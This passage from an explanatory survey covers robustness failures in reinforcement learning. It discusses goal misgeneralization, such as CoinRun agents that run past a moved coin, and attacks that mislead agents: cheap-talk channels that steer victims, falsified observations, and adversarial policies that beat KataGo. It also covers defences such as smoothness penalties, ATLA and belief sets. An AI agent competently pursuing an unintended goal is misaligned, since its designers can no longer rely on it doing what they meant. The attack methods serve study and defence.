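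Gradient descent that starts with all weights at 0 ends up between these extremes, at w₀ = n/(n + 1) for n levels. In a new level, the agent's action is then half the correct size if it trained on one level and 91% if it trained on ten. Adding levels helps only when it breaks the link between the irrelevant feature and the right action. If all the training levels share the same irrelevant input, w₀ stays at 1/2 however many levels there are.

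Song and colleagues ran linear experiments with 100 reliable inputs and 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent can't remove the agent's dependence on these inputs.

Larger networks often generalized better. In one test, agents saw only the level-specific features, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. The simplest of three convolutional networks memorized 30 levels but not 50, the second memorized two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorize even two. But size alone did not solve the problem. In CoinRun, a platform game, 13 of 16 architectures scored a perfect 10 on 100 training levels but only 3 to 6.5 on new ones. The level layouts also differed, so irrelevant features probably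 explain only part of that gap.

### Copying an expert's brake light

In imitation learning, the agent learns from a record of what an expert observed and did, without a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. If the network sees only the road, it has to learn to look for pedestrians instead.

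Suppose an expert brakes once in 100 time steps, for ten steps. An agent that copies the expert's previous action, as shown by the brake light, is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it matches the expert 98% of the time. It does equally well on recordings it has never seen, because the expert controls the light in those too. When the agent drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the agent never brakes and the light never comes on.

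de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard tasks, such as a small number drawn on the screen in Atari games. Agents with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never managed it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than agents without the number but played worse.

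The paper also cites an earlier simulated driving experiment in which agents that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, however, they averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for agents without this history. Memory can therefore make an agent trained by imitation perform worse, even when the history contains useful information.

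One remedy for misleading features is to train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find the best subset to hide. This search involves either trying some subsets in the environment or asking the expert what to do where the resulting policies disagree. Both search methods require more than the expert's recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids this by assuming in advance that the misleading feature is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where a human looked, which would help if, for example, a driver watched the road and not the dashboard.

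### A coin that is always on the right

An agent with a correct reward can make a similar mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

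Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent remains competent in a new environment but seems to pursue something other than the intended reward. An agent that simply got stuck would have a capability failure instead. They argue that the distinction matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage. They expect goal misgeneralization when the training environment is varied enough to teach robust skills but some simpler feature still correlates with the reward.

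PPO trains a policy together with a value function, and in CoinRun the two learned different things. The value function's estimates peaked just before the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, into places the value function rated lower. The agents collected displaced coins slightly more often than they would have by accident, so they may not have ignored them entirely.

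In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits "go to yellow things" just as well as "go to lines", so we can't call this an error without knowing what the designer wanted. In a third experiment, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and chests outnumbered keys two to one. When the ratio was reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

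CoinRun generates its levels at random, but that variety doesn't teach an agent to seek the coin if the coin is always on the right. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where the cheese was near the top right corner, modest variation in its position helped less. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

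Rare exceptions may not be enough because, like the few mismatched wall colours in the T-maze, they hardly affect the average return. Ignoring displaced coins in 2% of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.2 out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if training only approximately maximizes the average return. The paper proposes minimizing the worst expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one. The 2% of levels then matter a great deal because the agent's regret there can be as high as 10.

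In the paper's grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. These methods also can't help if the level generator always puts the coin in the same place.

### Easier games, lower scores

An agent that performs worse after a change may have relied on the wrong feature, or the new task may be harder. To help rule out the second explanation, most of the changes in HackAtari, a set of modified Atari games, simplify the game. The first release, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded it to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. HackAtari edits a game's memory while the game runs, so it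 can, for example, stop the cars in a road-crossing game without changing anything else.

The agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, then played the variations without further training. For comparison, the researchers analysed results from 128 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The table shows typical scores before and after the change. DQN is Q-learning with a convolutional network, and IMPALA is a distributed method with a more elaborate network.

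| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
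| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from plain images, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

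Pong provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A PPO agent used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was, and it lost badly once the opponent stood still, although the ball was as visible as before. Saliency maps for the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which could wrongly suggest that it tracked the ball directly.

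Other results are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, players can earn points by punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize this over rescuing the baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys also removes those points, so the agents' collapse may reflect the game's rewards more than any misleading observation. A network that has never seen a red ball may also fail to respond to one, even if it never relied on a false cue. The human players all played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice.

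Agents given information about objects were less sensitive to appearance. A PPO agent that received object masks instead of the full image scored 99 in the red version of Breakout and 12 in the altered Pong, compared with 4 and −15 for ordinary PPO. But it scored 0 in Freeway with the cars stopped, so having the objects' locations did not ensure that the agent used them correctly.

### Cheap talk

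The timer in Sonic became misleading by accident. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, asked how much harm an adversary could do by choosing such a feature deliberately. In their Cheap Talk MDP, the adversary picks a function f and the learner, called the victim, observes (s, f(s)) instead of s. The message f(s) has no effect on rewards or on what happens next:

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a) and R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a)

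for any two messages m and m′. The function stays fixed throughout the victim's training. The adversary can't hide the state, add randomness, or see the victim's actions or parameters. Possible real-world examples include an advertiser who rents a billboard that appears in driving data, or a trader who places orders too far from the market price to be filled.

Lu and colleagues first prove that the messages have no effect on a victim that stores its policy or values in a table, provided the table's initial entries don't depend on the message. Comparing two identical victims, one receiving the message f(s) and the other g(s), shows why.

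1. At the start, the first victim's entry for (s, f(s)) equals the second's entry for (s, g(s)), so both choose each action with the same probability in every state.
2. Messages don't affect transitions or rewards, so every sequence of states, actions and rewards is equally likely for both victims.
3. After the same sequence, both make the same update to the corresponding entries, which therefore still match.
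4. The same argument applies after every later update, so the victims behave identically throughout training.

Unlike the random digits that slowed Bakker's table-based agent, the message is always the same in a given state, so the victim has no extra entries to learn. The proof also relies on each update changing only the entries for observations the victim has seen.

The second proposition covers any victim guaranteed to find an optimal policy in every MDP. A Cheap Talk MDP is itself an MDP whose states are the pairs (s, m), so the guarantee still applies. The best possible values satisfy

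Q(s, f(s), a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, f(s′), a′)],

which is the original Bellman equation with an extra label on each state. The victim therefore ends up with the same return as it would without messages. The proposition doesn't limit how long this takes, and PPO with a neural network has no such guarantee in the first place.

### How an empty message does harm

In a network, an update for one observation also changes the output for others. Suppose a victim estimates values with a weighted sum of its inputs, and observes state A as (1, 0) and state B as (0, 1). An update for A then does not change B's estimate. If the adversary appends 2 in state A and −2 in state B, the observations become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2). An update that raises A's estimate by 1² + 2² = 5 units now changes B's by 2 × (−2) = −4. If the adversary appended 2 in both states, B's estimate would rise by 4 instead. The victim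 can still represent the correct values in either case, but its updates may keep undoing one another.

Lu and colleagues tested neural-network victims trained with PPO on four simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum, moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), and playing a miniature Breakout from the MinAtar collection. The short messages added two numbers to Cartpole's four readings and 32 to MinAtar's 400. Some adversaries learned to minimize the victim's average reward during training, while "allies" learned to maximize it. For comparison, other victims received random functions of the state or constant zeros.

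Victims that received hostile messages did far worse than those that received random or zero messages, and victims with an ally learned faster. In Cartpole, an ally's messages were even more useful than the outputs of a policy that had already learned the task, and adding message dimensions hardly increased the harm from hostile messages. Lu and colleagues also tried an adversary that kept changing its messages while the victim learned. This adversary had more freedom, but the victim eventually learned to ignore it. They attribute this to the adversary's failure to plan for the victim's long-term learning.

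To look for interference inside the network, they divided each Cartpole victim's experience into ten groups, from early to late in the episode, and compared the directions of the updates that each group would produce. Updates from early and late steps worked against each other when the messages were hostile, but pointed in similar directions when the messages came from an ally. This matches the two-state example, although the measurements come from one simple task and don't show that interference accounts for all of the harm.

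The full state was always visible, so missing information can't explain the harm during training. The weakness must lie in function approximation. If the adversary instead alters the real readings, it can make different states look alike, and the harm was much greater when Lu and colleagues allowed this.

An adversary can also use the channel to steer a victim after training. In Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher, messages during training made victims respond consistently to the channel, and the adversary then used different messages to move them towards goals it had chosen. The victims' performance on those goals was close to that of agents trained for them directly, even though the adversary had never encountered the particular victim. The two propositions don't cover this case, because the function changes after training. A table-based victim would then meet combinations of state and message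 for which it had never updated its table, and would act there as it did before training.

The adversary needs many complete training runs to learn these attacks. The Cartpole experiment used more than eight million victims, which took only two hours on four graphics processors because the task is so simple. The same method would be impractical for a victim that takes days to train. An attacker would also need a good simulation of the victim's task and learning method.

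Lu and colleagues recommend removing inputs that outsiders could control, which requires knowing which inputs those are. Filters designed for exogenous noise may miss them, because a cheap-talk message changes with the state. The message can therefore help an encoder predict the agent's past actions or future rewards, and training on either prediction does not push the encoder to discard it.

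## When an adversary falsifies what the agent sees

In the cheap-talk setting, the adversary can only add messages to a true observation. A stronger adversary changes the observation itself, for example by shifting a car's reported position or slightly altering the pixels of an image. The agent then chooses its action based on the false observation, while the environment still changes according to the true state.

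### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this problem as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). For each true state s, it adds to an MDP a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report to the agent. For a car with satellite navigation, B(s) might contain every position within three metres of the true one. The agent chooses its action based on the report, but the reward and the next state depend on s. The theory assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

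For a fixed policy π, the value of each state under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The minimum runs over the reports ŝ in B(s), the first sum runs over actions, and the second runs over next states. The report appears only in the policy, while the rest of the equation uses the true state. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct values. Finding the strongest adversary therefore means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are the reports and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

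Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the environment redraws the state at every step with equal probability. Action a pays 1 in state A and action b pays 1 in state B, while a mismatch pays 0. The adversary may swap the two reports, and γ is 0.9. An agent that sees the true state earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. These are the returns under the strongest adversary:

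| Policy | Start in A | Start in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 |
| Always play a | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Always play b | 4.5 | 5.5 |

An agent that trusts the report is wrong at every step because the adversary always swaps. An agent that always plays action *a* earns 1 immediately if it starts in A and 0 if it starts in B. From then on it averages 0.5 per step, which adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

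No policy is best from both starts. Let p be the probability of playing action a after the report "A", and q the probability of playing it after the report "B". In state A, the adversary picks the report that makes action a less likely, and in state B it picks the one that makes action b less likely. The two starting values then add up to 10(1 − |p − q|), which is at most 10, but a policy that was best from both starts would need a total of 11.

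Zhang and colleagues prove the same point with three states and γ = 0.99. The policy that earns 100 without an adversary earns 0 with one. Choosing actions by coin toss earns 50 from every state, while always taking the first action earns 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. The difficulty comes partly from how "best" is defined, since a designer who specifies how likely each starting state is can rank policies by their average. In the two-state example, if both starting states are equally likely, every policy that ignores the reports averages 5, and no policy does better.

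This problem isn't a POMDP, because in a POMDP the observation probabilities depend on the true state but not on the agent's policy. If the adversary always swapped the reports, regardless of the agent's policy, the two-state example would be a POMDP, and the agent could earn 10 by doing the opposite of what the report suggests. But an adversary that knows the agent's policy would then report the truth, and the agent would earn 0. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an SA-MDP with any fixed adversary is a POMDP. The agent therefore needs a single policy that performs well across a set of POMDPs, one for each possible adversary.

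### How much value an adversary can take

If false reports hardly change what the agent does, they should do little harm. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues turns this idea into a bound. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in any state the adversary may report instead. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.) Then the adversary can't reduce the value of any state by more than

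2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × D × (largest absolute reward).

The coin-tossing agent has D = 0 and loses nothing, but for most other agents the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 0.01, it equals 2 × 9,901 × 0.01 ≈ 198, although no agent can lose more than 100, the largest possible return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects a slight error in the constant, which should be 2/(1 − γ)². This raises the bound in the example to 200.

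A 1% change in behaviour can still greatly reduce an agent's total reward. Suppose the right action earns 1 at every step, a single wrong action ends all further reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that never errs earns 100. If false reports make it err 1% of the time, it earns 0.99/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50. This is the largest loss possible in any environment with these settings, because the agent earns its usual reward until the first changed action. If each mistake instead forfeits only that step's reward, the agent loses just 1. The harm an adversary can do therefore depends on how much a mistake reduces later reward, which D doesn't measure.

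### Penalizing sensitivity

The bound motivated a smoothness penalty, which trains the agent to act almost the same way on every report the adversary could substitute.

1. The program takes a batch of states from the agent's experience.
2. For each state, it looks for the allowed report that changes the agent's behaviour most.
3. It measures that change. For PPO, this is the squared distance between the two average actions, scaled by the randomness of the policy. For Q-learning, it is how close another action comes to overtaking the preferred one.
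4. It multiplies the total by a weight and adds it to the usual training loss.

In step 2, the program can search with gradients, which may miss the worst report. It can also use convex relaxation, which calculates a limit that no allowed report can exceed. A designer can sometimes use this limit to certify that no allowed report will change a particular action.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Q-learning version on Atari games, where the adversary could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range. DQN is the same deep Q-learning method that did badly when HackAtari altered its games. The penalized agents in this table used convex relaxation:

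| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Penalized, no attack | Penalized, attacked | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Road Runner, the penalized agent scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, although the certificates covered only 47.5% of its actions. An action without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable.

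Before this, researchers had mostly borrowed adversarial training from image classification. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes one such method from 2017, which periodically added falsified states to a Q-learning agent's stored experience. In the 2020 tests, agents trained this way scored −21, 0 and 9 under attack in the three games above, no better than ordinary DQN.

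The penalty also helped simulated robots in tests where an adversary could shift each sensor reading slightly. On a humanoid with 376 readings, the strongest of five attacks cut PPO's average score from 5,271 to 884. An agent trained with the penalty averaged 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. Agents trained on observations falsified by an older attack averaged less than 250 even without an attack.

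The penalty is based on the assumption that observations the adversary can substitute for each other call for similar actions. If the adversary in the T-maze can swap the sign, a strong penalty makes the agent ignore the sign. This secures the guaranteed 1.95, but the agent ignores accurate information if no adversary ever appears.

### Training against a learned adversary

A score under attack shows only how an agent fares against the attacks that have been tried. Finding the strongest adversary means solving an MDP, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary with PPO. This requires many practice runs against the agent but no access to its network. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the best earlier attack had reduced a PPO agent's average score from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary reduced it to −872, which means the robot moved backwards. It also exposed weaknesses in penalized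 agents. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the penalized agent's lowest average score was 3,668 under the earlier attacks and 2,908 under the learned adversary.

Smoothing a network can't remove every weakness. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent an exact table of values instead of a network. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell still repeatedly drove it into traps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. An agent that can't be sure of its exact position should take the wide bridge. To learn that, it has to consider where its mistakes would lead, but a smoothness penalty only compares its actions.

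ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) teaches the agent this through experience. It first holds the agent fixed while the adversary learns to minimize the agent's reward, then holds the adversary fixed while the agent learns from the falsified observations, and keeps alternating. This table shows average scores without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

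| Robot | PPO | PPO + penalty | ATLA | ATLA + memory | ATLA + memory + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → **1,772** |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → **3,239** |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → **4,806** |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → **3,765** |

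In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the penalty outperforms ATLA without memory on all four robots, although they write that ATLA does better on Hopper and Walker2d. The combination of ATLA, an LSTM and the penalty is the most robust on every robot, and it keeps much more of the clean score on HalfCheetah than the penalty alone. Memory without adversarial training did not help much. A PPO agent with an LSTM fell to −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant.

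On Hopper, no penalty weight that Zhang and colleagues tried brought the penalized agent up to the level of ATLA, which trains the agent against an adversary. The largest weight reduced the penalized agent's score when not under attack to 1,436.

### Making the training cheaper and better matched

ATLA needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, because the agent and the adversary each have to train while the other stays fixed. In the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues, ATLA used 20 million steps on Ant and 10 million on each of the other robots.

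Their own method, VALT (virtual alternative training), has no separate adversary to train. The adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's own Q-function can estimate which false observation would do the most harm. One version, VALT-EPS, mixes the observation that looks worst with random ones. The other, VALT-SOFT, makes an observation more likely the more harm it seems to do. The method builds on SAC, which can reuse stored experience, and needs between 0.5 and 3 million steps. The table again shows scores without an attack and under the most damaging one:

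| Robot | SAC | SAC + penalty | ATLA | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,297 → **3,212** | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → **5,180** | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 5,082 → 3,504 | 6,027 → **4,647** | 5,881 → 3,584 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 5,433 → 2,408 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → **2,757** |

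VALT's clearest success is on HalfCheetah, although its return there is about 45% lower than SAC's without an attack. On Walker2d, the simple penalty is the most robust. On Ant, PPO with the penalty scored 3,196 under attack, more than any other method in the table, but it took 10 million training steps. Hopper is a poor test of these defences because the attack barely lowers plain SAC's return there.

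The Q-function that makes VALT efficient can also help an attacker who obtains a copy of it. In four of VALT's eight results, including both on Ant, the most damaging attack used the agent's own Q-function to choose the false readings.

Andam and colleagues address a different problem, the need to search for a good penalty weight. They prove that two other robustness objectives, each combined with the smoothness penalty, also limit the gap between normal and worst-case returns. They then treat robustness as a constraint. The agent maximizes its return while keeping an estimate of its worst-case performance above a level that the designer still has to choose. The penalty's weight rises when the estimate falls below that level and drops otherwise.

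How strong the training adversary should be is a separate problem. If an attack corrupts the observations whenever the agent is on a narrow bridge, the agent may never get across and so may never learn what lies beyond. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit an attack by how much reward it leaves within reach. For every state and action, the best agent that knows the attack must still be able to earn at least

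Q(worst) + α[Q(clean) − Q(worst)],

where α is between 0 and 1. In the two-state example, the average return is 10 without an attack and 5 under the worst one, so α = 0.6 requires that 8 remain achievable. An adversary that swaps the reports at random 20% of the time meets this exactly, because an agent that follows the reports is right 80% of the time.

In practice, a learned Q-function estimates how different attack strengths would affect future reward, and the method uses these estimates to weaken the attack in critical states. The tests used HalfCheetah and started from a trained SAC agent. Agents trained against a constant attack strength did well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Choosing the strength at random gave broader robustness, and reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These results are encouraging,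 but the evidence is thin because it comes from one robot and three training runs per setting.

Some defences need no retraining. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a lunar lander and a simulated highway. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while averaging the last few observations consistently worked well. But the benchmark's attacks target the agent's network without taking the defence into account. An adversary that knew about the averaging could push several consecutive observations in the same direction, so these results may overstate how well averaging protects the agent.

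### Adversaries in the same world

An attacker can mislead an agent simply by acting in the same environment, without access to its sensors. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such adversaries against simulated humanoids that had learned simple physical games, such as running past a blocker. The adversary often won without playing the game normally. As the blocker, for example, it collapsed in an odd position, and the runner lost its balance and fell. The runner did much better against this adversary when it couldn't see the blocker's position, so the adversary had been winning largely through what the runner saw. Hiding the position also made the runner worse against ordinary opponents.

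The adversary in these games creates real situations in which the victim acts badly. The victim's observations are accurate, so it has no false report to detect or correct. A fixed adversary of this kind leaves the victim with an ordinary MDP, whereas a fixed adversary in an SA-MDP leaves it with a harder POMDP. Even so, experience with the Go program KataGo suggests that the problem is no easier to train away.

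*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version that barely searched ahead, and 973 of 1,000 against one that searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo then trained on positions from such games. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a network from May 2023 when the network barely searched, and none of 400 when it searched further. But after more training, the adversary could beat the updated networks too.

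*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the pattern continued in later rounds. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary to the training data. Another retrained adversary then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now searched 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are well below the original 97%, so the training seems to make the attack harder. Human players can easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo.

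These results show why a defence should be tested against an adversary that has had time to adapt to it. Someone who tested the May 2023 network only against the original adversary would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. A smoothness penalty would not be a natural remedy, because a single stone can change the best move in Go.

### Adversaries who leave nothing to learn

An adversary can also falsify observations only during training. Suppose the sign in the T-maze always shows the wrong direction during training and the right one later. An agent that doesn't know this learns to turn opposite to the sign, so it makes the wrong turn in every episode once the sign is correct. If it knew, it could reverse what it learned and earn the full 4.

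*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) removes this way out by making the falsification random. In the maze, the adversary would toss a fair coin before training and, on heads, swap the two signs throughout training. The agent then learns a consistent rule but can't tell whether it is the right one or its opposite. Even if the agent knows exactly how the adversary works, it averages 1.95 once the sign is correct.

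The general version uses rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory about how much information survives when a message may be distorted. Let X be the true dynamics of the environment and Y the dynamics that the agent experiences in training. The adversary chooses the probability of each Y given X to minimize the mutual information between them, subject to a budget for making changes. Lu, Lai and Xu prove that the agent's expected loss is at least

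ε × P(error).

P(error) is the probability that the best possible guess about X, given Y, is wrong. Any policy other than the best one for X must always lose more than ε. In the maze, the guess is wrong half the time and a wrong turn loses 4.1, so the average loss is about 2.05, which matches the gap between 4 and 1.95.

In a three-state example with two equally likely sets of dynamics, the agent lost 44.3% of the value it could have earned because of the attack, even though it knew the adversary's strategy and planned as well as possible. Its best policy was a compromise, optimal for neither set of dynamics. As in the SA-MDP, a policy that is best from every state may not exist.

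"Invincible" is accurate only if, as the paper assumes, the adversary controls what the agent experiences throughout training and the agent keeps its trained policy afterwards. In the maze, an agent that kept learning would discover the truth from its first reward at the junction. In the paper's main example, that would be too late. An attacker sends drones to find out whether a defender has strong air defences, and the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show any. The attacker learns nothing from the probes and then has to commit to a single large attack.

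## Using past observations to recover the true state

Most defences against falsified observations choose an action from the latest report alone. An agent that remembers earlier reports and knows how its environment changes can also check whether the latest report is possible. If a car was on one side of a city a second ago, a report that puts it on the far side must be false. Reports falsified by smaller amounts can also contradict each other.

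### Ruling out positions

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and an adversary may report any cell within 2 of the true one. A report of 5 means the agent is in cells 3 to 7. The agent takes one step to the right, so it is now in cells 4 to 8. The next report is 4, which on its own would allow cells 2 to 6. Only cells 4 to 6 fit both reports.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. If M is the set of states the agent holds possible, it takes action a and then receives report o, the update is

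M′ = {s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in M}

new M = M′ ∩ N(o),

where N(o) contains every state in which the adversary could have sent o. This belief is a set without probabilities. Bayes' rule would require the probability of each report in each state, and the agent doesn't know how the adversary chooses its reports.

The set shrinks only if the size of the lie changes. When every step succeeds, the number of cells left in the corridor is

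5 − (largest error so far − smallest error so far).

In the example, the errors could have been +2 and 0, +1 and −1, or 0 and −2, which leaves three possible cells. The adversary reveals the agent's exact position if it switches its error from +2 to −2, but reveals nothing if it always adds 2, because its reports then move exactly as the agent does. Uncertain movement also helps the adversary. If the agent might have slipped and stayed in place, the two reports leave four possible cells, 3 to 6.

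### Acting on the worst case

Sun and Zheng's agent then chooses the action whose worst Q-value over the set is highest:

a = argmax min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over the states s in M. Suppose digging is worth 10 in cells 4 to 6 and −100 anywhere else, while walking on is worth 2 everywhere. After a report of 4, an agent without memory has to allow for cells 2 and 3, so it walks on. An agent that remembers the report of 5 can safely dig.

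Training requires a clean environment in which the program can see the true state.

1. The program looks for the allowed report that would lead the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.
2. The agent receives this report and takes the action with the best worst case, or occasionally a random one.
3. The program moves Q(s, a) for the true state s towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent would take after the most damaging report about s′.

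Agents trained with a smoothness penalty choose actions based on the true state during training but on false reports of it afterwards. Sun and Zheng's agent applies the same rule to false reports both during and after training, and they attribute some of its robustness to this consistency.

They also prove an upper bound on how much value the agent loses compared with the best policy in an environment without attacks. The bound is proportional to how far an attacker may falsify the observations, but it includes the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 for γ = 0.99. It also grows with the number of states, so it gives little information about the loss on any particular task.

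Computing the exact set of possible states is impractical when states are continuous, so a recurrent network approximates it. The network keeps several weighted guesses, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. The program converts each particle into a predicted state and uses these predictions as the set. The network learns beforehand from runs in which both the agent and the attacker act randomly. Because the approximation can leave out the true state, the agent loses its worst-case guarantee.

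The test was a continuous grid world with gold to find and a bomb to avoid. Under a strong gradient-based attack, the agent averaged 176, compared with −53 for ordinary DQN and −100 for DQN with the smoothness penalty. Removing either part of the method lowered the score. An agent with pessimism but no memory averaged −71, and one that acted on a single guess from the recurrent network, without pessimism, averaged 46.

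### Cleaning up images

If an adversary adds a little noise to every pixel of a video game image, the result is almost never a picture the game itself could produce. Sun and Zheng use this fact to purify images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, which they train on clean game screens. When the agent receives an image, the program adds a little more noise and then runs the model's denoising steps. It repeats this to get several candidate screens, and the agent picks the action whose worst case across those screens is best.

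This table shows average scores over ten episodes. The attacker, PA-AD, uses reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal attack and can change each pixel by 1/255 or 15/255 of the brightness range. The WocaR defence adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, 1/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, 1/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
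|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −18.2 | −21 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN + smoothness penalty | 21 | 21 | −20 | 30 | 20.1 | 0 |
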